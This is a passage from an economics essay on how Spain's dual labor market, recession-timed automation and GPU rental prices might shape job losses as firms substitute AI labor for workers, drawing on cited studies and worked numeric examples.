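The study covers one recession, but other research suggests a similar effect over repeated cycles. James Costain, Juan Jimeno and Carlos Thomas, whose work Bentolila and colleagues cite, estimated that Spanish unemployment fluctuated 22% more than it would have if all workers had the same type of contract.

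### The construction bust

One objection is that Spain had a building boom and France did not. Employment in Spanish construction fell by 36% in two years. Construction had provided 13.3% of all jobs, so this removed almost 5% of Spanish employment, about half of the total loss. Building workers would have lost their jobs under French rules too, because houses were not selling.

Bentolila and colleagues answered this in two ways. First, they included the bust in the model. With only a general fall in productivity, the model could reproduce Spain's unemployment rate, but it predicted that the share of temporary workers would rise to 38%, when it actually fell to 27%. So they also made it harder to match unemployed workers with vacancies, as one would expect when builders have to look for other work in other regions. The model then matched both figures, and the 45% estimate already includes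 this change.

They also argued that temporary contracts had helped to cause the boom. In their account, when real interest rates in Spain fell by about 6 percentage points with the move to the euro, cheap temporary labor drew investment into construction, while rigid permanent contracts discouraged investment in riskier industries that needed skilled staff. This is plausible but hard to test, and Ireland had a similar building boom without a comparable two-tier labor market.

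The first answer is stronger, but it does not fully solve the problem. Bentolila and colleagues acknowledge that Spain's high share of temporary hires was partly a result of its large construction industry, so giving Spain the French share in the simulation also removes some of the effect of construction. Changing only the firing costs avoids this problem but probably understates the effect of the rules, because lower costs would also lead firms to offer more permanent contracts. A range of about 17% to 45% seems more defensible than the upper figure alone. Contract rules probably made Spain's unemployment crisis considerably worse, but even at the highest estimate, other causes account for more than half of the increase.

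### Spain's reform of December 2021

Spanish governments tried repeatedly to reduce temporary work after 1984, with little success. The share of employees on temporary contracts peaked at 34.6% in 2006 and fell to 21.9% by early 2013, mainly because so many temporary workers had lost their jobs. It rose again as the economy recovered.

The reform of December 2021 abolished the project contract, which could last up to three years, and limited most other temporary hiring to replacing absent staff or covering short-lived increases in work. It also added a charge for contracts of less than 30 days. At the same time, it widened the use of the intermittent open-ended contract, which had mainly served seasonal businesses. This contract is legally permanent, but the firm can suspend it at no cost when there is little work.

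Temporary employment fell quickly. Conde-Ruiz, García and colleagues (2023), in *Reforming Dual Labor Markets*, report a drop from 25% to about 17% of employees in the national labor force survey. CaixaBank Research's *Employment stability improves in Spain*, which uses a different measure, gives an average of 29.7% for 2014 to 2019 and 12.7% for 2024.

It is less clear that jobs became steadier. Conde-Ruiz and colleagues used daily social security records for the whole country up to March 2023 and found little change in how many jobs began and ended or how long they lasted. Workers became more likely to get a permanent contract, but permanent contracts also became more likely to end. CaixaBank Research reports greater stability, although it also found that job turnover had increased.

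The most detailed evidence concerns young people in their first job. *Does limiting temporary work improve employment stability?* (Felgueroso, García-Pérez and colleagues, 2026) covers 177,541 people under 30 who started work between 2014 and 2023.

| First job | 2014 to 2021 | 2022 to 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary contract | 86% | 46% |
| Regular permanent contract | 13% | 33% |
| Intermittent permanent contract | 1% | 21% |
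| Average length of first job | 100 days | 94 days |
| Average days worked in first year | 176 | 186 |

These averages could reflect other changes in the economy, and the reform applied everywhere at once, so there was no unaffected group to compare. Felgueroso and colleagues therefore compared provinces where firms had made unusually high use of temporary contracts, given their mix of industries, with the rest. Before the reform, young people in the high-use provinces were 7.3 percentage points less likely to start on a permanent contract, and their first jobs were 20.6 days shorter. The reform closed 87% of the gap in contracts but only 40% of the gap in job length.

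The main reason is that permanent jobs became shorter. In the more exposed provinces, about 75% of regular permanent contracts lasted at least a year before the reform, and fewer than 60% did afterwards. Many jobs that would once have been temporary now counted as permanent, which lowers the average length of permanent jobs even if no individual job became shorter. The drop therefore does not show that firms had begun to dismiss permanent staff more freely. Dismissals did not become a larger share of departures, and about 60% of those who left regular permanent jobs had quit, both before and after the reform.

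Some firms seem to expect their new employees to stay longer. Jessen and Victoria Lanzón (2026), in *Restricting Temporary Contracts Increases Firm-Provided Training*, examined 3.1 million online job postings from 2018 to 2024. In occupations that had relied more on temporary contracts, the share of postings that offered training rose by 4.3 percentage points relative to other occupations. Firms may not provide the training they advertise, but they have little reason to advertise it to people they plan to drop in three months.

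The reform has probably made young people's jobs slightly steadier, but much less than the fall in temporary contracts suggests. None of these studies covers a recession, which would be a stronger test of the reform. In the next recession, firms may suspend workers on intermittent contracts where they once let temporary contracts run out. Spain's employment offices do not count suspended workers as registered unemployed, so some of the rise in joblessness may appear only in the labor force survey.

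### The gap between people and AI

Spain's experience suggests that the gap in adjustment costs between two kinds of labor matters more for the volatility of unemployment than the average level of those costs. France and Spain had similar average employment protection, but Spanish firms had more reason to adjust only their temporary workforce. Elastic AI labor has no firing cost, so the gap between AI and a permanent employee is the employee's full firing cost. That gap is larger than the one between permanent and temporary workers in either country.

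However, a firm that cuts AI does not make anyone unemployed. In the honeymoon example, suppose the firm uses AI instead of temporary workers, at the same cost per unit of work. Just after AI becomes available, the firm keeps its 80 employees and has AI do the work of 20 more in good times. As people leave, its staff shrinks to 60, and AI does the work of 40 in good times. The firm then employs 60 people in both booms and slumps. Human employment never rises temporarily to an average of 90, and it ends up 25% lower without any dismissals. Unemployment would swing less than in Spain, but people who would have had temporary jobs in good times would need to find work at other firms.

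Young workers would probably be affected most in either case. In Spain and France, they held a large share of the temporary jobs and had poor prospects of getting a permanent one. With AI, many of those temporary jobs might not exist.

AI could also weaken labor hoarding, because a firm risks less by dismissing an employee if AI can take over the job at once. If this happened shortly before a recession, unemployment might rise temporarily above its long-run level, as it did in the Spanish simulation. When Spain adopted French rules in the model, dismissing permanent staff became cheaper, and unemployment first rose about 2 percentage points above the level at which it later settled.

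The 2021 reform also suggests that when a government restricts one flexible kind of labor, firms shift part of the turnover to the next cheapest kind. If a government limited firms' use of AI, some of them would probably return to agency temps or intermittent contracts. Felgueroso and colleagues propose charging firms for turnover itself, through higher social security contributions for those with unusually many short jobs. Such a charge makes sense when the alternative to a short job is a longer one. If the alternative is AI, the charge would make people more expensive relative to AI, and a firm could avoid it by not hiring the person.

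## Why firms replace workers during recessions and do not rehire

Agency temps and workers in Mexican export plants lost their jobs in slumps, but firms usually hired again when demand returned. After the US recessions since 1990, however, firms did not refill many of the clerical, sales and factory jobs they had cut. If AI follows the second pattern, each recession could permanently eliminate some human jobs.

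### Why a slump is a cheap time to reorganize

A firm gets less ordinary work done while it sets up AI to take over a job, and that lost work is worth less in a slump.

The worker from the earlier examples produces 130 a quarter in a boom and 85 in a slump. Suppose replacing this worker with AI costs the firm a full quarter of that output and then saves it 100 in total, in today's money. In a boom the firm would lose 130 to save 100, so it keeps the worker. In a slump it would lose only 85, so it replaces the worker and gains 15. It does not switch back when demand recovers, because the 85 is already spent and returning to a human worker would cost another quarter's output, now worth 130, plus 40 to recruit and train someone.

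A firm may even wait for a slump when reorganizing would already pay in the boom. Suppose the saving is worth 140, the next slump is 20 quarters away and the interest rate is 2% a quarter. Acting now earns the firm 10. Waiting earns it 55 in 20 quarters, which is worth 37 today. The firm does better to wait if

S − 130 < (S − 85) / 1.02²⁰,

where S is the total saving. This holds for any S below about 223.

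That limit is low. At this interest rate, a permanent saving of 4.5 a quarter, only 4.5% of the worker's wage of 100, is worth about 223. Recessions therefore affect when the firm reorganizes only for jobs where AI saves between 1.7 and 4.5 a quarter. If AI does the work for 20% less than the wage, the firm should reorganize at once, even in a boom. But if reorganizing costs ten times as much, the range becomes 17 to 45. Automation clusters in slumps only if reorganizing is expensive compared with what it saves.

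A firm has a further reason to switch to AI in a slump if it has already dismissed the worker. In a boom, it would also have to pay 40 in severance, which raises the cost of switching from 130 to 170. After a dismissal in a slump, the severance is spent whatever the firm does next, and reorganizing the empty job interrupts nobody. Giving the work to AI also saves the 40 that a new employee would cost when demand returns.

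A shortage of cash adds to the pressure to replace workers. Managers who spent the boom trying to fill orders turn to cutting costs, and some of the least efficient firms close, leaving their customers to firms with newer technology. But a firm that is short of cash may also be unable to pay for the technology that would replace its workers.

### Routine jobs in US recessions since 1990

The best-known evidence is in Jaimovich and Siu's *Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries* (2012), which they later updated with data to 2017. They counted an occupation as routine if it mostly involves following well-defined instructions, and they separated mental from physical work.

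| | Routine | Non-routine |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly mental | Secretaries, bank tellers, retail salespeople | Managers, physicians, computer programmers |
| Mainly physical | Machine operators, assemblers, mechanics | Janitors, bartenders, home care aides |

Routine jobs, which tend to pay mid-range wages, made up about 56% of US employment in 1982 and 42% in 2017. The number of routine jobs per adult was fairly steady until the late 1980s, then fell by about a quarter between 1990 and 2017.

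Of that fall, 88% took place during the period's three recessions or in the six months before or after each one. By the official recession dates, these spans total about 70 months, roughly a fifth of the period.

After the recessions that ended in 1970, 1975 and 1982, employment relative to population stopped falling within six months. After the next three recessions, it kept falling for 17 to 23 months, although output recovered almost as quickly as before. Jaimovich and Siu asked what would have happened if routine jobs had recovered as quickly as they had before. They replaced the actual path of routine employment after each of the three later recessions with the average path from the three earlier recoveries, adjusted for the size of the decline, and left non-routine employment unchanged.

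| End of recession | Months until employment stopped falling | Months if routine jobs had recovered as before |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 17 | 5 |
| 2001 | 23 | 5 |
| 2009 | 23 | 7 |

Without the loss of routine jobs, there would have been no jobless recoveries. Repeating the exercise for manufacturing alone does not remove them, so factory job losses cannot fully explain the pattern. The pattern also appears within states. In the two years after the 2009 recession, the median affected state lost additional jobs equal to a quarter of its losses during the recession. If routine jobs had recovered as they did after 1982, that state would have regained more jobs than it had lost.

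This exercise identifies which jobs failed to return, but not why. Routine work also moved abroad in these years, and job losses can be concentrated in recessions even if automation proceeds at a constant pace. Suppose that, out of 100 routine jobs, automation removes one every year and a recession temporarily removes six more, which return at one a year. Routine employment then falls by seven in the recession year and stays flat for the next six years, because each year's recovery offsets that year's automation. The whole decline occurs in the recession year, even though firms automated no faster then. The 88% figure fits steady automation about as well as it fits automation that speeds up in recessions, so showing that it speeds up requires evidence on what firms changed.

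### What employers asked for after 2008

Hershbein and Kahn (2016), in *Do Recessions Accelerate Routine-Biased Technological Change?*, used nearly 100 million online job advertisements from 2007 and from 2010 to 2015 to compare US metropolitan areas that the 2008 recession hit hard with areas it hit less hard. They measured each area's shock from the industries it had before the recession. Steady automation across the country would have raised skill requirements by about the same amount everywhere.

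By 2010, the share of job advertisements that specified a level of education had risen by 5.4 percentage points more in a hard-hit area (at the 90th percentile) than in a mildly hit one (at the 10th), a difference equal to 16% of the average share in 2007. In 2015, when unemployment in the two kinds of area had converged again, 76% of that difference remained. Experience requirements followed almost the same path. The increase occurred within occupations, so it does not simply reflect a different mix of jobs.

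Alicia Sasser Modestino, Daniel Shoag and Joshua Ballance concluded from a version of the same data that employers had asked for more only because so many good candidates were out of work. They found that requirements fell again as labor markets improved. Hershbein and Kahn replied that this finding relies heavily on a small dip in 2012, after which requirements rose again. Their own results also held when they allowed for the local supply of skilled workers. Individual firms kept 60% to 70% of their increases through 2015, which would be odd if they had only been taking advantage of a weak market.

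Hershbein and Kahn also found signs of new technology. Firms in hard-hit areas bought relatively more personal computers after the recession, and firms that raised their job requirements tended to invest more. This is a correlation, and a count of computers is a crude measure of automation. Still, together with the persistence of the new requirements, it is fairly good evidence that the recession changed how firms worked. They could not tell whether low opportunity costs, managers' attention or cheaper layoffs explained the timing.

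In hard-hit areas, routine physical jobs became scarcer and stayed scarce, while the skills employers wanted for them changed little. Routine office and sales jobs did not decline relative to other areas, but employers asked for more skills and paid somewhat better, so many people who used to qualify no longer did. Since AI mostly affects mental work, the office jobs may be the closer precedent. If so, a recession could harm workers by raising the skills they need to return to work, even where the number of jobs recovers.

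*Short-Run Pain, Long-Run Gain?* (Kopytov, Roussanov and Taschereau-Dumouchel, 2018) models an economy that is gradually moving from an older technology to one that needs more skilled workers. Firms prefer to switch in a downturn because they lose less output, and workers prefer to retrain then because they give up less pay. Both choices take resources out of current production, which deepens the recession but speeds up the transition. The model reproduces the long decline in routine employment and its sharp drop in the 2008 recession. This shows that the mechanism is large enough to matter under plausible assumptions, though other models could probably fit the same two facts.

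### Recoveries outside the United States

If technology caused jobless recoveries in the United States, it should have caused them in other rich countries too, since middle-wage routine jobs also declined there. *Is Modern Technology Responsible for Jobless Recoveries?* (Graetz and Michaels, 2017) tested this by comparing recoveries before and after 1985, using data on 28 industries and 71 recessions in 17 countries between 1970 and 2011.

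Output recovered more slowly after 1985, but employment did not recover significantly more slowly, even in industries that relied heavily on routine tasks or where industrial robots could do more of the work. Middle-skill workers in routine-intensive industries did no worse in recent recoveries than those in other industries. However, in industries that used a lot of information technology, employment grew more slowly in the first year of recovery, though not in the second.

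When Graetz and Michaels looked at the United States alone, they found the same pattern as Jaimovich and Siu. Their method can therefore detect technology-related jobless recoveries, which makes their failure to find any in other countries more convincing.

Jaimovich and Siu have some contrary evidence from 14 European countries. On average, in the year after a recession that came before 1990, employment rose by 1.4 times what it had lost. After later recessions, it fell by a further 0.7 times the loss. Dividing by the loss adjusts for the severity of each recession, but it gives enormous weight to recessions in which hardly any jobs were lost, and the results vary widely from one recession to the next. Jaimovich and Siu concede that the link outside the United States needs more study. On present evidence, Graetz and Michaels have the stronger case.

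The reason for the difference is unclear. According to a summary by IZA, the research institute that published their paper, Graetz and Michaels suggested that technology adoption may have differed between countries, or that US policies and institutions may be responsible. Longer unemployment benefits may have slowed hiring in US recoveries, and weaker unions may have made it easier to replace workers. Dismissal costs could also contribute. An employer that can lay people off cheaply in a slump can reorganize their jobs while they are gone, whereas one that keeps its workers still has the same staff when orders return. If so, AI would produce jobless recoveries mainly in countries where employees are already easy to dismiss.

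### Whether firms can afford new technology in a slump

Reorganizing costs firms less in a slump, but they also have less money for it. *Do Recessions Slow Technology Growth?* (Elfsbacka-Schmöller, Goldfayn-Frank and Schmidt, 2024) uses a survey in which Germany's central bank asked about 5,500 firms what they had planned to spend on research and new technology in 2020 and what they actually spent. Between a fifth and a quarter of firms made cuts, on average reducing spending on adopting technology by 70% and spending on research and development by 65%.

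Weak demand was one of the main reasons. Of the firms that kept to their plans, 46% said their business had not changed much, and about 30% said it had suffered but they had enough money to carry on. The pandemic recession was unusual because of the closures and generous public support, so the exact figures may not apply to other recessions. But the direction agrees with other evidence. Graetz and Michaels found that firms' use of information technology, like their use of other capital, rises in booms and falls in recessions, and that this had not changed since 1985.

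This is a serious problem for the simplest version of the theory, in which firms buy labor-saving technology during recessions, but less of one if firms buy it in the boom and cut staff in the slump. Suppose a firm has 100 employees, all busy. During the boom it introduces AI that would let it fill the same orders with 90 people, but it keeps all 100 because dismissals are costly and profits are good. Then orders fall by 10%. Without AI, the firm would need 90 people, but now it needs only 81, so it dismisses 19. When orders recover, it rehires nine. The recession appears to have destroyed ten jobs permanently, even though the firm had adopted the AI years earlier.

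The investment limit also applies only in part to AI that firms pay for as they use it. A machine that costs 300 and saves 20 a quarter takes almost four years to pay for itself, and a firm with 100 in the bank cannot buy it. AI that costs 80 a quarter and replaces a wage of 100 saves 20 in the first quarter. Even after paying 40 in severance, the firm recovers its money in six months, so a shortage of cash gives it a reason to switch.

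But the same feature gives firms less reason to wait for a slump. A firm that has already set up AI can move one more task to it in a boom, as soon as the price is low enough. Firms that still have to pay for setup are the most likely to time the change to a recession, but a cash shortage could stop them. Waiting is also less attractive when AI gets cheaper quickly, since a firm that waits five years for a slump gives up more and more savings. Replacement by AI may therefore be less concentrated in recessions than earlier automation was. The dismissals could still cluster in recessions, as in the example of the firm with 100 employees.

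### AI in the next downturn

In a 2024 speech, *Crisis Amplifier?*, Gita Gopinath, then the second-ranking official at the International Monetary Fund, argued that AI could turn an ordinary downturn into a deep and prolonged crisis. She said that profitable firms can afford to automate and still keep their workers, so the full extent to which technology can replace people becomes clear only when a downturn forces firms to cut costs. She expected AI to threaten a wider range of jobs than earlier automation, including skilled office work, and cited an estimate that 30% of jobs in advanced economies were at risk of replacement. Mass unemployment could then lead to unpaid debts and trouble for banks. She described this as a significant risk rather than a prediction.

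Two of the historical claims in the speech are too strong. Gopinath said that nearly 90% of automation-related job losses since the mid-1980s had occurred in the first year of recessions. Jaimovich and Siu measured the decline of routine jobs, whatever its cause, and their windows run from six months before each recession to six months after it. Gopinath also attributed Western Europe's jobless recovery after the financial crisis almost entirely to lost routine jobs, which is hard to reconcile with the results of Graetz and Michaels.

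The 30% figure is not in itself unusually large, since routine jobs made up about half of US employment in the period Jaimovich and Siu studied. The danger would be greater than before if AI threatens the jobs in this 30% in addition to the remaining routine ones, or if it can replace a larger part of each job. Both seem plausible given how far AI has advanced since 2024, but the estimate does not establish either.

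Gopinath, by then a professor at Harvard, repeated the warning in March 2026. The Harvard Gazette's *Economists weigh consequences of war, tariffs, AI* quotes her as saying that a recession in a few years could bring job losses "much bigger than what was seen after the great financial crisis". Her proposals in 2024 included more generous unemployment insurance, more training, and an end to tax rules that favor spending on automation over spending on people. She did not support a special tax on AI. If firms cut staff mainly in recessions, the tax change would have to come well before one, because it affects the automation they install during the preceding boom.

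The AI industry could itself cause a recession. NPR's *What if an AI bubble bursts — and that accelerates AI job losses?* (2026) describes a "double whammy" in which investors could lose their money and workers could still lose their jobs. AI companies have borrowed hundreds of billions of dollars for data centers and power supply. If competition drives down the price of AI, they may not earn enough to justify that spending, and a collapse in investment could start a recession. Employers would then want to cut costs just as AI was getting cheaper.

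The dot-com bust is a partial precedent. Investment in technology collapsed, but the technology remained. Routine employment fell by 6.2% in the two years around the end of the 2001 recession, even though the recession was mild. Growing imports from China were also eliminating factory jobs then, so the bust was not the only cause. NPR notes that firms may have less to invest in AI during a downturn and that AI may help workers more than it replaces them. An AI bust would be most dangerous for employees of firms that had already set up AI and whose suppliers stayed in business.

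### Why displaced workers are slow to find other jobs

Employment can stay low after a recession even if new jobs appear elsewhere, because the people who lost their jobs may not be able to do the new ones. In an ordinary recession, many of them can wait for their former employer or a similar one to hire again, but when firms have reorganized the work, these workers have to change occupation.

Changing occupations is harder when technology affects many similar jobs at once. *The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies* (Fan, 2025) classified 862 US occupations by the skills they require and by how many of their tasks AI or older automation could do. AI mostly affected occupations that need similar mental skills. When an office worker's job disappears, the jobs they could most easily move to are therefore probably shrinking too.

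Fan's estimates suggest that people change occupation very slowly at first. The short-run elasticity is 0.07, so a 10% fall in an occupation's relative pay reduces its workforce by roughly 0.7%. In the long run, the average response is more than forty times as large. In a scenario where AI reaches the scale of earlier automation by 2030, moves between occupations initially absorb less than a third of the shift in demand, compared with about two-thirds under past automation, which spread gradually. The rest of the shift lowers pay in the affected occupations. Fan used a 2024 AI model to judge which tasks AI could do, so the range of affected jobs is probably wider now.

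The number of people looking for a new line of work at the same time also matters. Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too fast to adjust*, assumes that training places, instructors and job counseling are limited in the short run. The number of displaced people who return to work each year is

M = Z × (1 − e^(−ρU/Z)),

where U is the number still looking, Z is the most that the system can handle in a year, and ρ is the rate at which people would return if there were no queue. With few people looking, M is close to ρU and each person returns quickly. With many, M approaches Z and everyone waits longer.

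The reference values are 1.26 for ρ and about 2.6% of the workforce a year for Z. Suppose firms replace 5% of the workforce over ten years, at 0.5% a year. The queue then settles at about 0.4% of the workforce, and the average wait is a little under eleven months. If firms instead replace the same 5% all at once in a recession, 2.8% of the workforce is still looking for work after one year and 1.2% after two. With unlimited capacity, those figures would be 1.4% and 0.4%. These calculations leave out people who give up looking. Replacing workers all at once makes the recovery weaker, even though firms eliminate the same number of jobs.

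In the full model, Levy Yeyati compares two paths that eventually automate the same 35% of work. If going from 10% to 90% of that total takes 14.6 years, 8% of displaced workers leave the labor force for good. If it takes 4.4 years, 26% do. The unemployment rate does not count these people. The model has no recessions, and its capacity for training and hiring is an assumed scenario because nobody has measured it. With half that capacity, the shares rise to 24% and 45%. The exact figures are therefore uncertain, but the finding that faster automation drives more workers out for good depends only on training and hiring being unable to expand as fast as layoffs.

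This also complicates the claim in Kopytov and colleagues' model that a recession is a good time for workers to retrain. That holds for one worker, but if everyone retrains at once, they slow each other down. Levy Yeyati estimates that one more displaced worker at the busiest point of the slower path costs the others in the queue a total of 1.3 years of average earnings. Five years later, the cost is less than 0.5 years. Employers do not pay this cost, so they have no reason to consider it when deciding to reorganize during a slump.

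## How quickly the supply and price of AI labor can adjust

A single firm, like those in the earlier examples, can buy as much AI labor as it wants at the going price and stop at any time, because its purchases are too small to affect the price. But all firms together draw on one stock of chips, data centers and electricity, which takes months or years to expand and hardly shrinks in a recession. If they all try to cut back on AI at once, its price will fall, perhaps so far that they keep using it and cut staff instead.

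### The shortage of early 2026

Most AI systems run on graphics processing units (GPUs), specialized chips that come mainly from the US company Nvidia. AI companies own some of their chips and rent others from cloud providers by the hour. *Is AI Computing Power Becoming a Commodity?* (Belt and Thomas, 2026) reports that the rent for an H100, a chip Nvidia released in 2022, fell from about $8 an hour in early 2024 to $1.96 in late 2025. Most observers expected it to keep falling as Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips arrived, but it rose. *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, puts the hourly rent on a one-year H100 contract at $1.70 in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026, an increase of 38%.

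Demand grew much faster than supply. Customers of OpenAI's programming interface used 6 billion tokens a minute in October and 15 billion at the end of March, according to The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute* (2026). Memory chips became several times more expensive, and server makers raised their prices by more than their costs had risen, so some cloud providers delayed or abandoned projects. By March, short-term capacity was sold out for every type of GPU, and customers had booked all the new capacity due to come online until August or September.

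Higher rents did little to relieve the shortage within those six months. The head of the cloud company Vultr blamed long waits for hardware, slow construction and a lack of unclaimed electricity through 2026. Supply grows quickly from year to year. In June, the bank JPMorgan estimated that shipments of new AI chips would rise from 10.1 million in 2025 to 16.3 million in 2026 and 23.3 million in 2027, as Parekh (2026) notes in *AI*. But the chips that arrive in a given month mostly depend on orders and building decisions made long before.

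AI services responded to the shortage largely by limiting use. GitHub put new limits on its Copilot coding assistant in April. Windsurf, a rival coding tool, set daily and weekly quotas, and Anthropic tightened its session limits and temporarily offered double usage at off-peak hours. OpenAI decided to close its video app Sora, partly to free compute for coding and business products. Anthropic's programming interface was available 98.95% of the time over the 90 days to April 8, so it was down for about 23 hours. At the 99.99% that established cloud providers usually achieve, it would have been down for 13 minutes.

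So in early 2026 even a single firm could not always add AI labor immediately. The outages alone would hardly change how many employees a firm keeps. In the earlier core-staff example, having AI unavailable 5% of the time raised the ideal staff only from 88 to 90. Usage limits are a bigger problem for a firm that relies on AI as a buffer, because they are most likely to apply when many firms are busy and want extra capacity.

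Since then, AI companies have begun to pass more of their costs on to customers. In April, Anthropic started moving business customers from flat subscriptions to a fee of $20 per user plus a charge for every token, and OpenAI made a similar change for its coding agent Codex. Belt and Thomas expect that prices will next start to follow demand through the day, as wholesale electricity prices do. If that happens, a shortage or surplus of chips will affect the price of AI labor much faster than it did under flat subscriptions.

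Rents continued to rise for most of the year, with sharp interruptions. The rent on a Blackwell chip rose by 48% in the two months to April. In May, the rent on an H200, an improved H100, fell from $7 to about $4 in three weeks, according to BeInCrypto's *Nvidia’s Most Important Rental Chip Just Got 40% Cheaper*. By mid-November it had risen to nearly $8. The technology newsletter ARPU reported that Amazon's cloud business raised its prices for reserving powerful GPUs by 20% in the summer.

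### Unsold servers in November 2026

In late November the chip rental market appeared to turn. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a "sudden overhang of supply" in recent weeks. According to that report, as cited by the Chinese financial news service 财联社 in *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026), rents on multi-year contracts for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had fallen by 30% to 40% in a few weeks.

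SpaceX, which rents out chips in its AI data centers, cut its price for small groups of Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12. After Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 of SpaceX's H200 chips, SpaceX offered them to other customers for early 2027 at about $5 an hour, below the market rate of $6.53. SpaceX had good reason to find new customers quickly, because most of its leases are short and a large number of newer chips will arrive next year.

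This episode shows that owners with unsold capacity may cut rents within weeks. It doesn't show what happens in a recession, since US unemployment was only 4.0% that month. According to 财联社, rents fell mainly because new US export controls had left a temporary surplus of chips on the American market, and because AI companies wanted fewer new chips as borrowing had become more expensive and data centers were taking too long to build.

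It is too early to call this a lasting glut. The rent on a B200, one of the Blackwell chips, was still 48% higher than in late August, and the drop in May had reversed within six months. SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, said rents were falling for deployments of roughly 5,000 chips or fewer but rising for some large, tightly connected clusters, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026). Musk has an interest in this view, but rents for different sizes and chips have diverged before.

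### The long fall in the cost of a given capability

These swings are small compared with the long-run fall in the cost of a given level of AI performance. In September 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year (*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*). At that rate, a task that costs $10 today would cost 77 cents in a year and 6 cents in two.

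Estimates of how fast AI prices fall vary a lot with the task and the level of performance. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites research that found annual declines of about 3-fold on one mathematics benchmark and 24-fold on another, and other work in which token prices fell between 10-fold and 1,000-fold. Cheap AI may also come to depend less on rented chips. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that the best freely available models that can run on a consumer's own GPU were a year or less behind the leading models.

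A 13-fold annual fall is about 19% a month. Even if AI companies passed on all of a 40% rise in rents, it would set the decline back by only six or seven weeks.

The price of AI can fall even while chip rents are rising. *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* (SpaceX资讯, 2026) reports that the average price of Anthropic's tokens fell from $1.46 to $0.75 per million between late August and late November, while B200 rents rose by 48%. A chip would have had to produce almost three times as many tokens to bring in as much money relative to its rent. Better software may explain part of this. Customers may also have shifted to cheaper models, or Anthropic may have accepted less profit per token.

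Total spending on AI has not fallen as older capabilities have become cheaper, because users keep moving to newer models and giving them more to do. Anthropic's bill for computing and related infrastructure was almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Chip rents and usage limits therefore matter most for work that only the newest models can do well. The long fall in cost matters far more for simpler work, where it contributes to replacement of workers that lasts beyond the slump.

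### Why chips keep running in a slump

A data center is expensive to build but fairly cheap to run. Building one megawatt of AI capacity costs between $43 million and $57 million, according to figures that the investment newsletter Cape Fear Advisors collected from company filings and bank estimates in *Adding It Up* (2026). Spread over five years, that is $8.6 million to $11.4 million a year. At $80 per megawatt-hour, the electricity for that megawatt costs about $0.7 million a year, or $1.1 million including cooling and other overhead. If staff and repairs bring the running cost to $2 million a year, it is still less than a quarter of the yearly building cost.

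The owner has already spent the construction money and cannot recover it by switching the chips off. At a rent of $4 million, the owner earns $2 million more than the running cost. That is much too little to repay the investment, but idle chips would earn nothing. Microsoft pays the data center company IREN $9.7 million a year per megawatt under a five-year contract. A rent of that size could fall by almost 80% before switching off made sense. Some owners would go bankrupt long before then, but whoever took over their chips would face the same choice and would probably keep them running.

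Rents for AI chips can fall while the chips stay on the market. The average rent for Nvidia's A100, introduced in 2020, fell from about $2.40 an hour to $1.65, and some small providers charged as little as $0.40, according to a report that TrendForce summarized. SemiAnalysis found that when chips were plentiful, before late 2025, cloud providers competed on price to keep them in use.

Providers of on-demand computing capacity, which customers can rent without a long contract, usually keep prices unchanged for long periods and let the share of chips in use rise and fall. They cut prices only once too many chips are idle. For some months at the start of a slump, AI could therefore absorb part of the shock, until prices fall far enough to bring the idle chips back into use.

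Wages adjust much more slowly. The economist Truman Bewley interviewed more than 300 managers, labor leaders and others in the early 1990s and found that employers avoided cutting pay in a recession, mainly because they feared the effect on morale. Pay can also fall only so far, because people have to live on it. So if AI and employees compete for a shrinking amount of work, the price of AI is likely to fall before wages do.

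### How a 10% fall in work becomes a 20% fall in employment

Suppose an economy needs 200 units of work a quarter. AI does 100 units, the most the available chips can handle, and 100 employees do one unit each. The wage is 100 per unit, and AI costs 105 per unit because firms pay a premium for being able to drop it. Then a recession reduces the work needed to 180 units.

At first, each firm follows the core-staff formula and cuts AI. Twenty units of AI capacity stand idle, and all 100 employees keep their jobs. But then the owners of the idle chips cut their prices. Once AI costs less than the wage, firms stop using it as a buffer and start giving it work that employees used to do. This continues until AI is doing 100 units again. That leaves 80 units for people, so a 10% fall in work becomes a 20% fall in human employment.

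This is the opposite of the result for a single firm, in which AI absorbed the whole shock. One firm can cut its use of AI without affecting the price, and other customers take the chips it gives up. In a recession those customers are cutting back too, so the chips stay in use only if AI becomes cheap enough to replace people.

Firing costs slow the process. If dismissing an employee costs 40 and firms expect the slump to last four quarters, the AI has to cost less than 90 for a dismissal to pay. If it costs between 90 and 100, firms keep their current employees but have no reason to replace those who leave. If 1.5% of employees quit each month, employment falls from 100 to 80 in about 15 months without any dismissals. A short recession might end before most of that decline happened.

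The size of the effect depends on how much of the work AI already does:

fall in human employment = fall in work / (1 − s),

where s is AI's share of the work before the slump and both falls are in percent. If work falls by 10%, human employment falls by 11% when AI's share is a tenth, 20% when it is half, and 40% when it is three-quarters. While AI does a small part of an economy's work, this mechanism adds little to a recession.

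The same arithmetic applies in a boom. If work rises to 220 units and firms can't get more chips, they need 120 people instead of 100, so human employment rises by 20%. A chip shortage like that of early 2026 should therefore help job seekers, at least where people can do the work instead of AI.

### What would weaken the effect

The example assumes that AI capacity is fixed and fully used, that AI can take over the work employees are still doing, that wages do not fall, and that cheaper AI does not bring in more work. The table shows how some of these assumptions affect the result.

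| Change to the example | Total work | Work done by AI | Work done by people | Change in human employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 180 | 100 | 80 | −20% |
| 10 units of AI stay idle | 180 | 90 | 90 | −10% |
| 20 units of AI stay idle | 180 | 80 | 100 | 0% |
| Lower prices or wages bring back 10 units of work | 190 | 100 | 90 | −10% |
| Chips already on order add 10 units of AI | 180 | 110 | 70 | −30% |

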